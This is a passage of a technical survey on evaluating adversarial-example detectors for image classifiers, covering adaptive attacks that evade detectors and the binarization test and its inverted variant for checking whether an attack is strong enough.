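- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the activity of the classifier's dense layers for ordinary and adversarial images.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's answer with that of a twin network that first transforms the image, on the theory that adversarial images are more sensitive to the transformation.
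- The steganalysis detector borrows a method for finding hidden messages in images, and looks for unusual patterns in the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives success rates at false positive rates of 5% and 50%, for a budget of 1% of the pixel range and for the more common 8/255 (about 3%).

| Detector | Attack | SR@5, 1% | SR@50, 1% | SR@5, 8/255 | SR@50, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
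| Honeypot | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| | Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| | Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Steganalysis | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

The makers of the honeypot defence had reported that attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues write that their attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time even at a 50% false positive rate, but their table gives a success rate of 92–93% for that setting. The makers of the honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis defences confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their detectors. This was a useful check, particularly for the honeypot defence, because Bryniarski and colleagues had converted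 its models to different software.

Orthogonal descent is the more sophisticated method, but selective descent did much better against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget. Someone who had tried only orthogonal descent would have put that detector's failure rate at 37% instead of 83%. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the difference. The gap disappears at 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, so testing only at the usual settings would not have revealed it. Both attacks take only minutes on CIFAR-10, so there is little reason to run just one. Bryniarski and colleagues also discourage others from applying their method blindly.

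### Detectors without usable gradients

The steganalysis detector sorts the differences between neighbouring pixels into bins and counts how many fall in each. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every count the same, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent makes no progress.

Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count with the sum of the differences in the bin, divided by the bin's nominal value. If ten differences of 2.1 fall in the bin for 2, the true count is 10 and the approximation is 21/2 = 10.5. Unlike the true count, the approximation changes smoothly as the pixels change, so they used it to compute gradients. They then tested the resulting images on the detector with true counts.

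A common form of this trick is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack computes the output with the real component and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still recommends BPDA for components without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues warn that it works only when the component is already almost differentiable.

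Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the detector's gradient. A detector by Hu and colleagues flags an image if random noise changes the classifier's answer too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the answer. The first test catches images too close to the boundary between two classes, and the second those too far from it. Hu and colleagues' own adaptive attack summed four loss terms and used BPDA for two of them.

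Tramèr and colleagues' attack was much simpler. They used PGD to find a confidently misclassified image, then ran a binary search along the straight line between it and the original. If only the noise test flagged the current point, they moved away from the boundary, and if only the step test flagged it, they moved towards the boundary. If both flagged it, they started again with a new adversarial image. This reduced the system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

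### Imitating an ordinary image

Another way to evade a detector is feature matching, which makes the classifier's internal response to an adversarial image resemble its response to an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues used it against a detector by Roth and colleagues.

That detector also relies on noise. It measures how far the predicted class leads each other class, then adds random noise many times and measures the average lead again. If the lead over some class shrinks by more than a threshold, it flags the image. Let $z_i$ be the score for class $i$, $y$ the predicted class and δ the noise. Leaving out a normalisation step, the shrinkage is

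$$\big[z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\big].$$

A made-up example shows why standard attacks fail. Suppose the detector flags an image when noise shrinks the predicted class's lead by more than 3. Noise reduces an ordinary image's lead from 8 to 7, so it passes. PGD keeps pushing the target class's score up and might reach a lead of 30, which noise cuts to 12. The detector flags that image because the lead dropped by 18. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise then puts the original class ahead by 5, a drop of 5.1, so the detector flags this image too.

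Averaging PGD's loss over the noise isn't enough either. It makes the wrong answer more stable under noise, but PGD still makes that answer's lead abnormally large when no noise is added. Roth and colleagues had tested this attack, and it rarely succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise the distance between the two images' class scores:

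$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2.$$

The matching loss gives the adversarial image a normal lead as well as the wrong class. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the classifier every time. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but their detector caught only 17% of these images, and a slower version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detector caught none.

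The first version never uses the detector's output or gradient, but it still takes the detector into account because its loss follows from an analysis of what the detector measures. Feature matching is therefore also useful when a detector's own statistic is hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues tried and failed to minimise such a statistic directly for a defence based on generative models. They then matched the features that the defence's CIFAR-10 classifier took as input, and this attack succeeded every time.

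Feature matching may fail against a classifier trained on adversarial examples, because it is much harder to make that classifier's scores for one image match its scores for an image of another class.

### Detectors that judge a whole set of images

Some detectors examine many images together to decide whether the set is adversarial. They often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar images are within each of two sets with how similar they are between the sets. Applied to raw images, Grosse and colleagues' version missed even Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attack, with as many as 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in the set. Newer versions compare the network's internal features and work far better. One of them, SAMMD, needs only 30 images to detect PGD every time.

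Kaya, Zafar and colleagues found in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (2022) that feature matching doesn't fool statistical detectors. Each image may look normal on its own, but the detectors still recognised over 60% of sets of 100 images at most layers. This is partly because two images with similar features at one layer may have quite different features at another, so a single guide image can't work for all layers.

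Their attack imitates a whole set of ordinary images instead. It changes a batch of 250 images together to minimise

$$\gamma \sum_{i} \mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g, X') + \sum_{j} L(x'_j, t_j),$$

where $X'$ is the attacked batch, $X_g$ is a random set of ordinary images, and $i$ runs over the layers. Covering every layer turned out to be necessary. When Kaya and colleagues matched features only at the fifth layer, detection there fell to 3%, but a detector at the fourteenth still recognised every set. With all layers included, the attack fooled the classifier 97% of the time, and detectors at each layer recognised 0–3% of sets of 100.

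The weight γ matters as much here as λ does elsewhere. The table gives results for SAMMD with sets of 300.

| γ | Classifier fooled | Sets detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

The imitation isn't perfect. SAMMD detected 78% of sets when given 2,000 adversarial images, half of them used to tune its test, though few defenders will have that many.

The attack also works on detectors that judge one image at a time. To catch 95% of PGD examples, the detector of Roth and colleagues had to flag 56% of ordinary images. To catch 95% of the new examples, it had to flag 88%, compared with 95% for random guessing. That is a strong result for an attack that wasn't adapted to this detector, though Tramèr and colleagues evaded the detector completely with a tailored attack. A general-purpose attack like this one is a good place to start, but a detector that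 withstands it still needs to be tested with an attack designed for that detector.

### Choosing an attack

Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack that covers the whole defence and adding complexity only when it fails, because it is easier to diagnose why a simple attack failed. The table gives suggested starting points.

| Situation | Attack to try first | What may go wrong |
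|---|---|---|
| The detector is an extra class in the classifier | Ordinary targeted attack on the whole network | The attack uses the undefended classifier by mistake |
| The detector is a separate network with smooth gradients | Combined function, or weighted loss with many values of λ | One term dominates |
| Results depend heavily on λ | Selective and orthogonal descent | Steps undo each other, or the better of the two goes untried |
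| The detector examines scores or features | Feature matching | A robust classifier resists matching, or the detector judges whole sets |
| The defence uses random numbers | Average the loss over many draws | The loss itself is unsuitable |
| The detector counts, rounds or runs a search | Smooth stand-in, or a search guided by the detector's verdict | The stand-in behaves differently from the real component |

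With any of these, the attack should check at every step whether the image fools both the classifier and the detector, and keep the first image that does. Selective descent in particular may reach such an image and then move away from it, so checking only the last step can understate the success rate.

### What attacks of 2025 and 2026 changed

Recent attacks cover more kinds of systems, but many still use a weighted sum. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran four detector-aware attacks on every detector, ranging from a single gradient step to a 100-step version of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. They used the same images and random starting points for every detector, so differences between detectors don't come from random variation in the attacks. But all four attacks minimise the same kind of combined loss, so a flaw in that loss would affect them all.

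*USAD* (2026) tests a detector for sets of images with an attack that maximises the classifier's total loss minus the detection statistic, without weighting the two terms. A single image usually has little influence on a statistic for a whole set, so the classifier's loss may dominate. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, sets attacked with a weight of 1 were more than three times as detectable as those attacked with a weight of 32. The right weight for *USAD*'s statistic may be different, and finding it would require testing a range of weights.

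Evading a detector can make an attack less effective. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether a model that finds objects and a model that outlines them agree about the same image. An attack on both models cut their precision scores to 0.12 and 0.37, with a consistency of 0.34. Adding a term for agreement to the attack raised consistency to 0.52, but the precision scores recovered slightly, to 1.2 and 2.7. *SpaNN* (2025) similarly reports that adversarial patches did less damage when the attacker optimised them to evade the detector. The same patches also got past detectors they weren't designed for. Two of these, Jedi and Themis, did far worse than they had against the defence-aware attackers in their own papers, which suggests that those papers' tests were too weak.

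*KoALA* (2025) supports its detector with a proof as well as attacks. The detector assigns a label with each of two similarity measures and flags the image if the labels disagree. If four assumptions and a further inequality hold, no perturbation can make the two labels agree, so no attack can evade the detector. But the inequality depends on the image, and it concerns changes to the image's features, not its pixels. An evaluator would have to check how many images satisfy it at the stated pixel budget and attack the rest.

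Results from a detector-aware attack also need careful reading. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes detectors for models that connect images and text. One of them measures the distance from an image's features to their nearest neighbours in a batch of clean examples. The paper's attack on this detector uses a fixed weight of 0.1 and a different clean batch from the one used for detection. Using a different batch is fair if the defender draws a new one each time.

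For two versions of the image-text model CLIP, the first detector's AUC fell from nearly 100% to 60–74%, where guessing gives 50%. The AUC of a second detector, based on how the distances to neighbours grow, fell in one case from 99% to 32%, so the adversarial images usually looked more normal to it than the clean ones. It did better elsewhere, with AUCs of 84–95% for CLIP on another dataset. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that their method remains robust, but the first detector's results hardly support that.

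In a few other cases the AUC rose under the detector-aware attack, for example from 74% to 90% for a model called ALBEF on one dataset. The batch sizes differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, an attacker who knows about the detector can still use the oblivious attack, so this knowledge shouldn't make the attacker worse off. When it appears to, the most likely cause is a flaw in the attack, and the lower of the two AUCs is the fairer estimate of the detector's strength.

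## Planting an adversarial example to test the attack

Zimmermann and colleagues call their control the binarization test. It resembles the positive control in a medical laboratory, where staff run a test on a sample known to contain the virus to check that the test can detect it. The tester turns the defended classifier into a two-class classifier, plants an adversarial example within the budget, and runs the attack unchanged.

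"Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations" compares a defence evaluation to a mathematical proof, since both try to show that something is impossible. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding one faulty step, without proving the opposite. Similarly, an attack that fails the binarization test invalidates the evaluation, even if nobody has broken the defence. The defence may still be robust, but the attack's failure to break it is no longer evidence of that.

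The planted example tests the attack, whereas Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use planted examples to test the defence. They mislabel a few training images and measure how small a change makes the trained model return the original label.

### Building the two-class classifier

The test splits the classifier into a feature extractor, $f^*$, which contains every layer except the last, and the readout. The tester keeps $f^*$, so anything in those layers that disrupts the attack's gradients stays in place, and replaces only the readout. Each test image $x_c$ gets its own new readout:

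1. Draw random inner points, which are images at a distance of less than ξε from $x_c$, with ξ a little below 1. Add $x_c$ itself to this group.
2. Draw one or more random boundary points at a distance of exactly ε.
3. Run all these images through $f^*$ and record their features.
4. Train a linear readout $g$ to assign the inner points to class 0 and the boundary points to class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
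5. Rescale the readout's outputs to the range of the original classifier's scores.
6. Attack the new classifier $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$, starting from $x_c$, and record whether the attack finds an image within ε that $h$ assigns to class 1.

The share of test images on which the attack succeeds is the test score.

Step 4 guarantees that an adversarial example exists. The new classifier assigns $x_c$ to class 0 and the boundary point to class 1, and the boundary point is within the budget. To a person, the boundary point looks like the original image with some faint noise. The two classes have no meaning outside the test. The attack can succeed with any class 1 image within the budget, not just the planted one.

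Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few images, all for one defence that behaves randomly. An evaluator who skips many images should report how many, because the score then covers only the images that were easy to separate.

The rescaling in step 5 matters because some attacks fail when a classifier's scores are very large or very small. Suppose the score for class 0 is 200 higher than the score for class 1. The probability of class 1 is then about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to step in. If the new readout had this problem and the original didn't, the attack would fail because of a fault in the test. Multiplying the readout's weights and constant term by the same positive number corrects the range of the scores without changing any decision.

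### A worked example

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the features are just the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, in units of 1/255, and that the budget is 8. The tester plants one boundary point by adding 8 to some values and subtracting 8 from the rest, at random. Let $s_j$ be +1 where the tester added and −1 where the tester subtracted. A linear readout can recognise this pattern by averaging how well an image's changes agree with it:

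$$r(x) = \frac{1}{3072}\sum_{j=1}^{3072} s_j\,(x_j - x_{c,j}).$$

The original image scores 0 and the planted one scores 8. Random changes agree with the pattern about as often as they disagree, so the inner points score close to 0. With 999 inner points drawn from within 95% of the budget, the highest score would be about 0.26, so any cut-off between 0.26 and 8 separates the two groups.

PGD solves this problem easily. The gradient of $r$ gives the right direction to change each pixel value, so with a step size of 2 the score rises to 2, 4, 6 and 8. Blind random search can match the pattern only by luck.

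The difficulty depends on where the tester puts the cut-off. Let κ (kappa) be the cut-off's position between the highest-scoring inner point (κ = 0) and the planted point (κ = 1). The table compares a random search with an attack that changes every value by the full 8 but gets some of the directions wrong. The random search tries 400 images, half drawn from anywhere within the budget and half from its corners, where every value changes by 8.

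| κ | Cut-off | Random search succeeds | Directions the attack can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | Over 99% | 1,486 (48%) |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 86% | 1,471 (48%) |
| 0.5 | 4.13 | Practically never | 743 (24%) |
| 0.9 | 7.23 | Practically never | 148 (5%) |
| 0.999 | 7.99 | Practically never | 1 (0.03%) |

An attack that gets a tenth of the directions wrong, perhaps because the defence adds noise to the gradients, reaches a score of 6.4. It passes at κ = 0.5 and fails at κ = 0.9. A real network's features respond to the pixels in a much more complicated way, and there are probably many ways to reach class 1, so a κ of 0.999 is less extreme than it looks here. Some attacks on real defences get perfect scores at that setting.

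### Adding the detector

When the defense includes a detector, the planted example must be one that the detector doesn't flag. Zimmermann and colleagues call this version the regular test. The tester draws boundary points until the detector doesn't flag one, then trains the readout as before. The tester leaves the detector unchanged because adapting it to the new classes might take a lot of tuning. The attack succeeds on an image only if it finds a joint success, meaning a class 1 image within the budget that the detector doesn't flag.

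The number of redraws depends on how often the detector flags random noise. The tester needs five draws per image on average if the detector flags 80% of boundary points, and a thousand if it flags 99.9%. If it flags all of them, this construction is impossible, and the tester would have to find an unflagged point another way.

Feature-matching attacks need an ordinary image from another class to imitate, but no ordinary image belongs to the new classifier's class 1. The tester therefore supplies random images as reference points, chosen so that the detector doesn't flag them and they lie outside the budget ε, at a distance of ηε from the original with η above 1. The readout learns to put these in class 1 too. At the published setting of η = 1.75 and ε = 8/255, the reference points lie 14/255 from the original, so the attack can imitate their features but can't return them as a solution because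 they exceed the budget.

If the detector rarely flags anything in the new problem, the regular test may not expose an attack that ignores the detector. The version with the reversed goal is meant for that case.

### Setting the difficulty

If the test is too easy, any attack passes. If it is too hard, the planted example may be more difficult to find than the adversarial examples in the real defence, and a good attack may fail. The tester can adjust three things:

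- More inner points make the test harder, because the readout learns to assign more of the region around the image to class 0.
- More boundary points make it easier, because there are more planted examples to find.
- A higher κ makes it harder, because it leaves a smaller class 1 region around the planted example. The tester changes κ by shifting the readout's constant term after training.

To measure the difficulty, Zimmermann and colleagues run a random search on the same modified classifier, with roughly as many samples as the attack makes queries. The share of images on which it finds an adversarial example is the random attack success rate. It is a sensitive measure at the easy end. If a share $q$ of random samples are adversarial, the chance that at least one of 400 is adversarial is

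$$1 - (1-q)^{400}.$$

A $q$ of 0.17% is enough for 400 random samples to have a 50% success rate. In their experiments, where the planted examples were at corners of the budget, taking half of the 400 samples from corners raised the random success rate significantly. They consider this higher rate a more realistic estimate of the difficulty.

They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. Their earlier workshop paper limits the starting point to the hardest version that is computationally feasible. If the attack never reaches a near-perfect score, it has failed. If it does reach one, the evaluator compares that score with the random attack success rate at the same setting, and a small gap means that the attack is poor. They start with the hardest version because wrongly passing a weak attack is more dangerous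 than wrongly failing a strong one.

This procedure can pass a bad attack if the tester is free to lower κ. In the worked example, an attack that gets 40% of the directions wrong reaches a score of 1.6. It fails at κ = 0.5, but at κ = 0.17 it succeeds every time while random search still practically never does, so the gap between them is as large as it can be. The tester should therefore report the κ at which the attack passed, and compare attacks only at the same κ. The published experiments avoid the problem by using a κ of 0.999 throughout.

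Sometimes the test can't be made hard enough. For Zhang and Wang's defence, random search succeeded on over 75% of images even with 9,999 inner points, so a high score there is little evidence that the attack is strong.

### Three attacks on one defence

Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the effect of κ with a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, which has no detector and trains the classifier to keep the features of different classes far apart. They ran three attacks on it:

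| Attack | How it works | Robust accuracy it leaves | Test score as κ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | The defence's original evaluation | 32.32% | Falls |
| AutoPGD | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 8.16% | Falls |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class | 0.71% | Stays at 100% |

The random attack success rate also falls as the test gets harder. Only the attack that does best against the real defence keeps its perfect score, so someone who ran only an easy version could have missed the difference between the three attacks.

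An attack that fails a hard version of the test can still produce valid counterexamples, but it can't establish how robust the defence is. AutoPGD failed such a version, yet it cut robust accuracy to 8.16%, which is more than enough to refute the defence. Its estimate of robust accuracy was still at least 7 percentage points too high, and the original PGD estimate was at least 31 points too high. These results cover one defence, chosen as an illustration, so they don't show that test scores always rank attacks correctly.

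### The published settings

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Test images | 512 random images from the CIFAR-10 test set |
| Budget | 8/255, or 0.01 for the honeypot detector |
| Inner points | 999, or 9,999 for Zhang and Wang's defence |
| Range of inner points | Up to 95% of the budget |
| Boundary points | 1, or 10 for a defence by Zhang and Xu |
| Position of boundary points | Corners of the budget |
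| κ | 0.999 |
| Distance of reference points | 1.75 times the budget |
| Random search | 400 samples, 200 of them from corners |
| Detector's false positive rate | 5% |
| Pass mark | 95% |

The experiments took about 2,500 hours in total on one RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. This works out to about 190 hours for each of the 13 defences, including both the original attacks and stronger ones. Zimmermann and colleagues have published a reference implementation and the code for their case studies.

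The pass mark is less precise than it looks. An attack needs at least 487 successes on 512 images to reach 95%. If its true success rate is 95%, the sampling error at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{512}} \approx 0.019,$$

or about two percentage points either way. Scores of 94% and 96% are therefore hard to tell apart, and with only 100 images the error would be more than four points. Zimmermann and colleagues report no error bars, on the grounds that their sample is large enough for the results not to vary much. That is reasonable for an attack that scores 30%, but one that lands near the pass mark should get a second run with more images. Reducing the error to one point would take about 1,800.

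### Mistakes to avoid when implementing the test

The paper's appendix swaps the symbols ξ and η. In the main text, ξ sets how far out the inner points can lie, and η sets the distance of the reference points. The appendix gives a gap of "η = 0.05" between the inner and boundary points and a reference distance of "ξ = 1.75". In the main text's notation, these settings are ξ = 0.95 and η = 1.75. Anyone who copied the appendix's values into the main text's formulas would draw inner points from well outside the budget and put the reference points very close to the original image.

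The definition of κ is also confusing. The appendix defines it as the distance from the boundary point to the cut-off, divided by the distance from the boundary point to the nearest inner point. Under this definition, a κ of 0.999 would put the cut-off next to the inner point, which gives the easiest possible test. But Zimmermann and colleagues write that a larger κ brings the cut-off closer to the boundary point, which fits their account of how the difficulty changes. The worked example above uses this second meaning.

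A third slip affects the detector version. In the pseudocode, the detector returns 1 for an image it flags, but the boundary points selected are also those for which it returns 1. They should be points that the detector doesn't flag, as the text correctly states. Someone who followed the pseudocode would plant a flagged image and then use the attack to search for an unflagged one, which might not exist.

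A simple check catches all three mistakes. Before running the attack, the tester can submit the planted image as if it were the attack's answer and confirm that it is within the budget, that the readout puts it in class 1 and that the detector lets it through. To see where the cut-off lies, the tester can also print the readout's output for the original image, the nearest inner point and the planted point. The tester can also measure how far the inner and reference points are from the original.

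### A later use of the test

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to a defence that has no detector and had attracted cautious enthusiasm. The defence processes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. AutoAttack, the attack used in the original evaluation, left a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10, but that evaluation found the planted adversarial example only 60% of the time.

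That result gave them reason to distrust the 61.8% but did not show what was wrong with the attack. They traced the problem to the defence's randomness and to the rule for combining the layers' predictions, both of which gave the attack misleading gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images as they improved a PGD attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
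| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack a copy that simply averages the layers, then transfer the images | 32.6% |
| Also average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% |
| Also use more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Taking the better result for each image from this attack and a second one reduced robust accuracy to 10.9%. None of these techniques was new, so the makers of the defence could have found the problem if they had run the test and followed up on the result.

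Their report also shows why the tester should check distances separately from the attack. An earlier version had a bug in a multi-stage attack. Each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes could grow by up to 8/255 per stage. An attack with this bug would do better on a planted-example test than it should because it searches a larger region. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate script to evaluate them against the original images and defence.

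### Models that need another construction

The procedure assumes that the classifier ends in a linear readout, as most neural networks do. For other classifiers, the tester has to build a two-class version of whatever mechanism makes the final decision. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for two defences:

- A defence by Verma and Swami combines several readouts, so they trained a set of two-class readouts.
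- A defence by Pang and colleagues maps each image to a point and returns the class whose fixed prototype is nearest. They assigned one prototype to the inner points and another to the boundary points, then retrained the linear layer that maps features to prototypes.

They think a similar adaptation is possible for classifiers that take a vote among the most similar training images. It may be impossible for classifiers based on generative models, which estimate how likely the image would be under each class, because they have no separate readout to replace.

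Replacing the readout also affects detectors that depend on it. In the eleven-class network of Grosse and colleagues, the detector is one of the readout's classes, so replacing the readout would remove the detector. One solution is to keep the old readout alongside the new one and use it only to decide whether to flag the image. If a detector works from the classifier's scores, the tester has to decide whether to give it the old ten scores or the new two. Using the old scores keeps the detector closer to the one under test, but the attack then has to deal with two readouts at once.

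## Reversing the attack's goal to see whether it uses the detector

An attack can pass the regular test without using the detector. Suppose an oblivious attack always fools the two-class classifier. It then succeeds whenever the detector doesn't flag its output. If the detector flags 5% of the outputs, the attack succeeds 95% of the time, which is the pass mark.

Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the defender tuned the detector for the original classification problem, so it may rarely reject anything in the new one. There, the attack only has to find something like the original image with faint random noise. A detector that treats such images as ordinary will flag them at about its false positive rate, which was 5% in the published experiments.

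The inverted test requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector flags, rather than one it misses. A detector-aware attack can pursue either goal. An attack that ignores the detector runs the same way for both goals, so if 95% of its outputs go unflagged, it should score about 5% on the inverted test.

### Running the inverted test

The tester makes four changes to the regular test:

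1. Draw random boundary points until the detector flags one, and plant that one.
2. If the attack needs reference points outside the budget, choose ones that the detector flags.
3. Negate the detector's decision wherever the attack uses it.
4. Count a success only if the attack returns a class 1 image within the budget that the real detector flags.

Everything else, such as the step size and the number of steps and restarts, should stay the same, because the aim is to judge the attack that produced the reported result.

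How to carry out step 3 depends on the attack. If the detector flags images whose score $g$ exceeds a threshold $φ$, the negated detector has the score $-g$ and the threshold $-φ$. A weighted loss $L + \lambda g$ becomes $L - \lambda g$. In selective and orthogonal descent, the detector step changes sign. The step for fooling the classifier in orthogonal descent stays the same, because removing its component along $-\nabla g$ is the same as removing it along $\nabla g$. A feature-matching attack imitates a flagged reference image instead of an unflagged one.

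Finding a flagged point to plant takes the most random draws when the detector rarely flags inputs, which is also when the inverted test is most needed. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that flagged examples must exist, since a detector with any robustness has to catch some adversarial examples. But those examples may look nothing like random noise. If random draws never produce a flagged point, the tester could attack the original classifier with PGD and plant one of the resulting images that the detector catches. PGD changes most pixels by the full amount that an L∞ budget allows, so such an image would normally already lie on the boundary of the allowed region.

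### The four possible outcomes

Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to pass both tests. They take passing only one as a sign that the attack targets the classifier but not the detector. This is often correct, but the table lists other explanations.

| Regular test | Inverted test | If the attack is oblivious | If the attack is detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Its outputs share the planted point's status | It can find both flagged and unflagged examples |
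| Pass | Fail | The detector rarely flags its outputs | It can evade the detector but not set it off |
| Fail | Pass | The detector flags nearly all its outputs | It can set off the detector but not evade it |
| Fail | Fail | The detector flags some outputs and not others, or the attack often fails to fool the classifier | It is too weak in both directions |

An attack that fails only the regular test is a bigger problem than one that fails only the inverted test, because the regular test has the same goal as a real attack. If a detector-aware attack can't set off the detector, that may not matter in practice. But the evaluator still has to show that the attack takes the detector into account, for example by pointing to the part that uses the detector and showing that it affects the results.

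### Why an oblivious attack can't do well on both

The two scores of an oblivious attack are linked. Let $s$ be the share of its outputs that fool the two-class classifier within the budget, and let $p$ be the share of those that the detector flags. In the regular test, the attack succeeds when its output fools the classifier and goes unflagged. In the inverted test, it succeeds when its output fools the classifier and the detector flags it. The scores are

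$$R = s(1-p), \qquad I = sp.$$

Adding them gives

$$R + I = s \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \min(R, I) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Whatever the detector does, the lower score can't exceed 50%, which it reaches when the detector flags exactly half of the attack's outputs. With the usual 512 test images, sampling error could raise a true score of 50% to about 54%, still far below the pass mark.

The sum of the scores also helps diagnose an attack. An attack that scores 80% and 70% fails both tests, but its scores add up to 150%, more than any oblivious attack should reach. It apparently uses the detector but is too weak, so more steps or a better step size might fix it. If the sum is below 100%, the attack could be oblivious or just a poor detector-aware attack, and the evaluator has to read its loss function or code to find out.

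The derivation assumes that $s$ and $p$ are the same in both tests. That isn't guaranteed, because the tester plants different points and trains different readouts.

### The ML-LOO detector

The clearest published example is the detector in *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which is based on how much each pixel matters to the classifier's answer. The detector sets each pixel to zero in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Yang and colleagues noticed that these importance scores are more spread out for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. They measure the spread by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

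That measure works for adversarial images near the boundary between two classes, but not for those the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. The full detector therefore also records how setting each value to zero affects neurons in the middle layers, and combines the measurements in a logistic regression trained on ordinary and adversarial images.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on examples from six standard attacks. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, it caught 82% to 99% of the examples, depending on the attack, at a 5% false positive rate. It did worst against an attack that changes a few pixels at a time. For another CIFAR-10 classifier, the range was 72% to 99%.

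They also criticised a competing detector because it relies on a second neural network, which an attacker could fool at the same time as the classifier. But an attacker can try this against any detector, including theirs. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the attack in the original evaluation targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted test.

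These scores fit an oblivious attack. They add up to 89%, so if $s$ and $p$ were the same in both tests, the attack fooled the two-class classifier 89% of the time and the detector flagged 0.63/0.89, or about 71%, of those outputs. The detector evidently fired often on the modified problem, so the regular test was enough to expose the attack. The published results include no clear case of an attack that passed the regular test and failed the inverted one, which is the situation the inverted test was designed for.

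Zimmermann and colleagues then wrote a new attack that uses PGD to raise the classifier's loss while matching the features of a non-adversarial image. It scored 99% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

Tramèr's argument would also have cast doubt on the original figure. A robust accuracy of 99% at 8/255 implies a classifier that is 99% robust at 4/255, but the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench in April 2026 correctly classified only 93.68% of unmodified images. This comparison makes the claim implausible but doesn't show what is wrong with the evaluation, while the test scores suggest that the problem is the attack.

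### When an oblivious attack can pass both tests

An attack that ends up close to the planted point will usually get the same verdict from the detector as the planted point itself. In the regular test, the tester plants an unflagged image, so the attack's output goes unflagged. In the inverted test, the planted image is flagged, and so is the output. Writing the shares separately for each test, the sum becomes

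$$R + I = s_R(1-p_R) + s_I\,p_I,$$

which can reach 2 when $p_R$ is 0 and $p_I$ is 1.

In the previous section's worked example, plain PGD recovers the planted image exactly. It would score 100% on both tests with any detector, even though it never uses the detector.

A high κ makes this more likely because it shrinks the class 1 region around the planted point. At κ = 0.999 in that example, the output can differ from the planted image in at most one pixel direction. The setting that best exposes a weak search can therefore hide that an attack is oblivious. Real networks probably have many other routes to class 1, and the original attack on ML-LOO shows that an attack's outputs don't always share the planted point's status. Zimmermann and colleagues also used κ = 0.999 when testing that attack, and it still failed both tests.

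The simpler of two ways to deal with this is to run an attack known not to use the detector, such as PGD on the classifier alone, through both tests at the same settings. If that attack passes both, then passing them is no evidence that the attack under evaluation uses the detector.

The other way is to plant a flagged and an unflagged point in the same classifier and label both as class 1. The tester then runs the attack on that classifier twice, once for each goal, using the same reference points in both runs if the attack needs them. For an oblivious attack, the problem is the same in both runs, so $s$ and $p$ are exactly equal and the expected scores can't add up to more than 100%.

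### Attacks that only filter their results

An attack may use the detector without letting it guide the search. Suppose it produces $n$ candidates with an oblivious method and submits one that gets the desired verdict from the detector, if there is one. If every candidate fools the classifier and the detector flags each one independently with probability $p$, the scores are

$$R = 1 - p^n, \qquad I = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

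At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 10$, both scores are 99.9%. The attack passes easily, but its success against the real defence depends on how often that defence's detector flags the attack's candidates.

| Share of candidates flagged | Regular score with 10 candidates | Candidates needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 90% | 65% | 29 |
| 99% | 10% | 299 |
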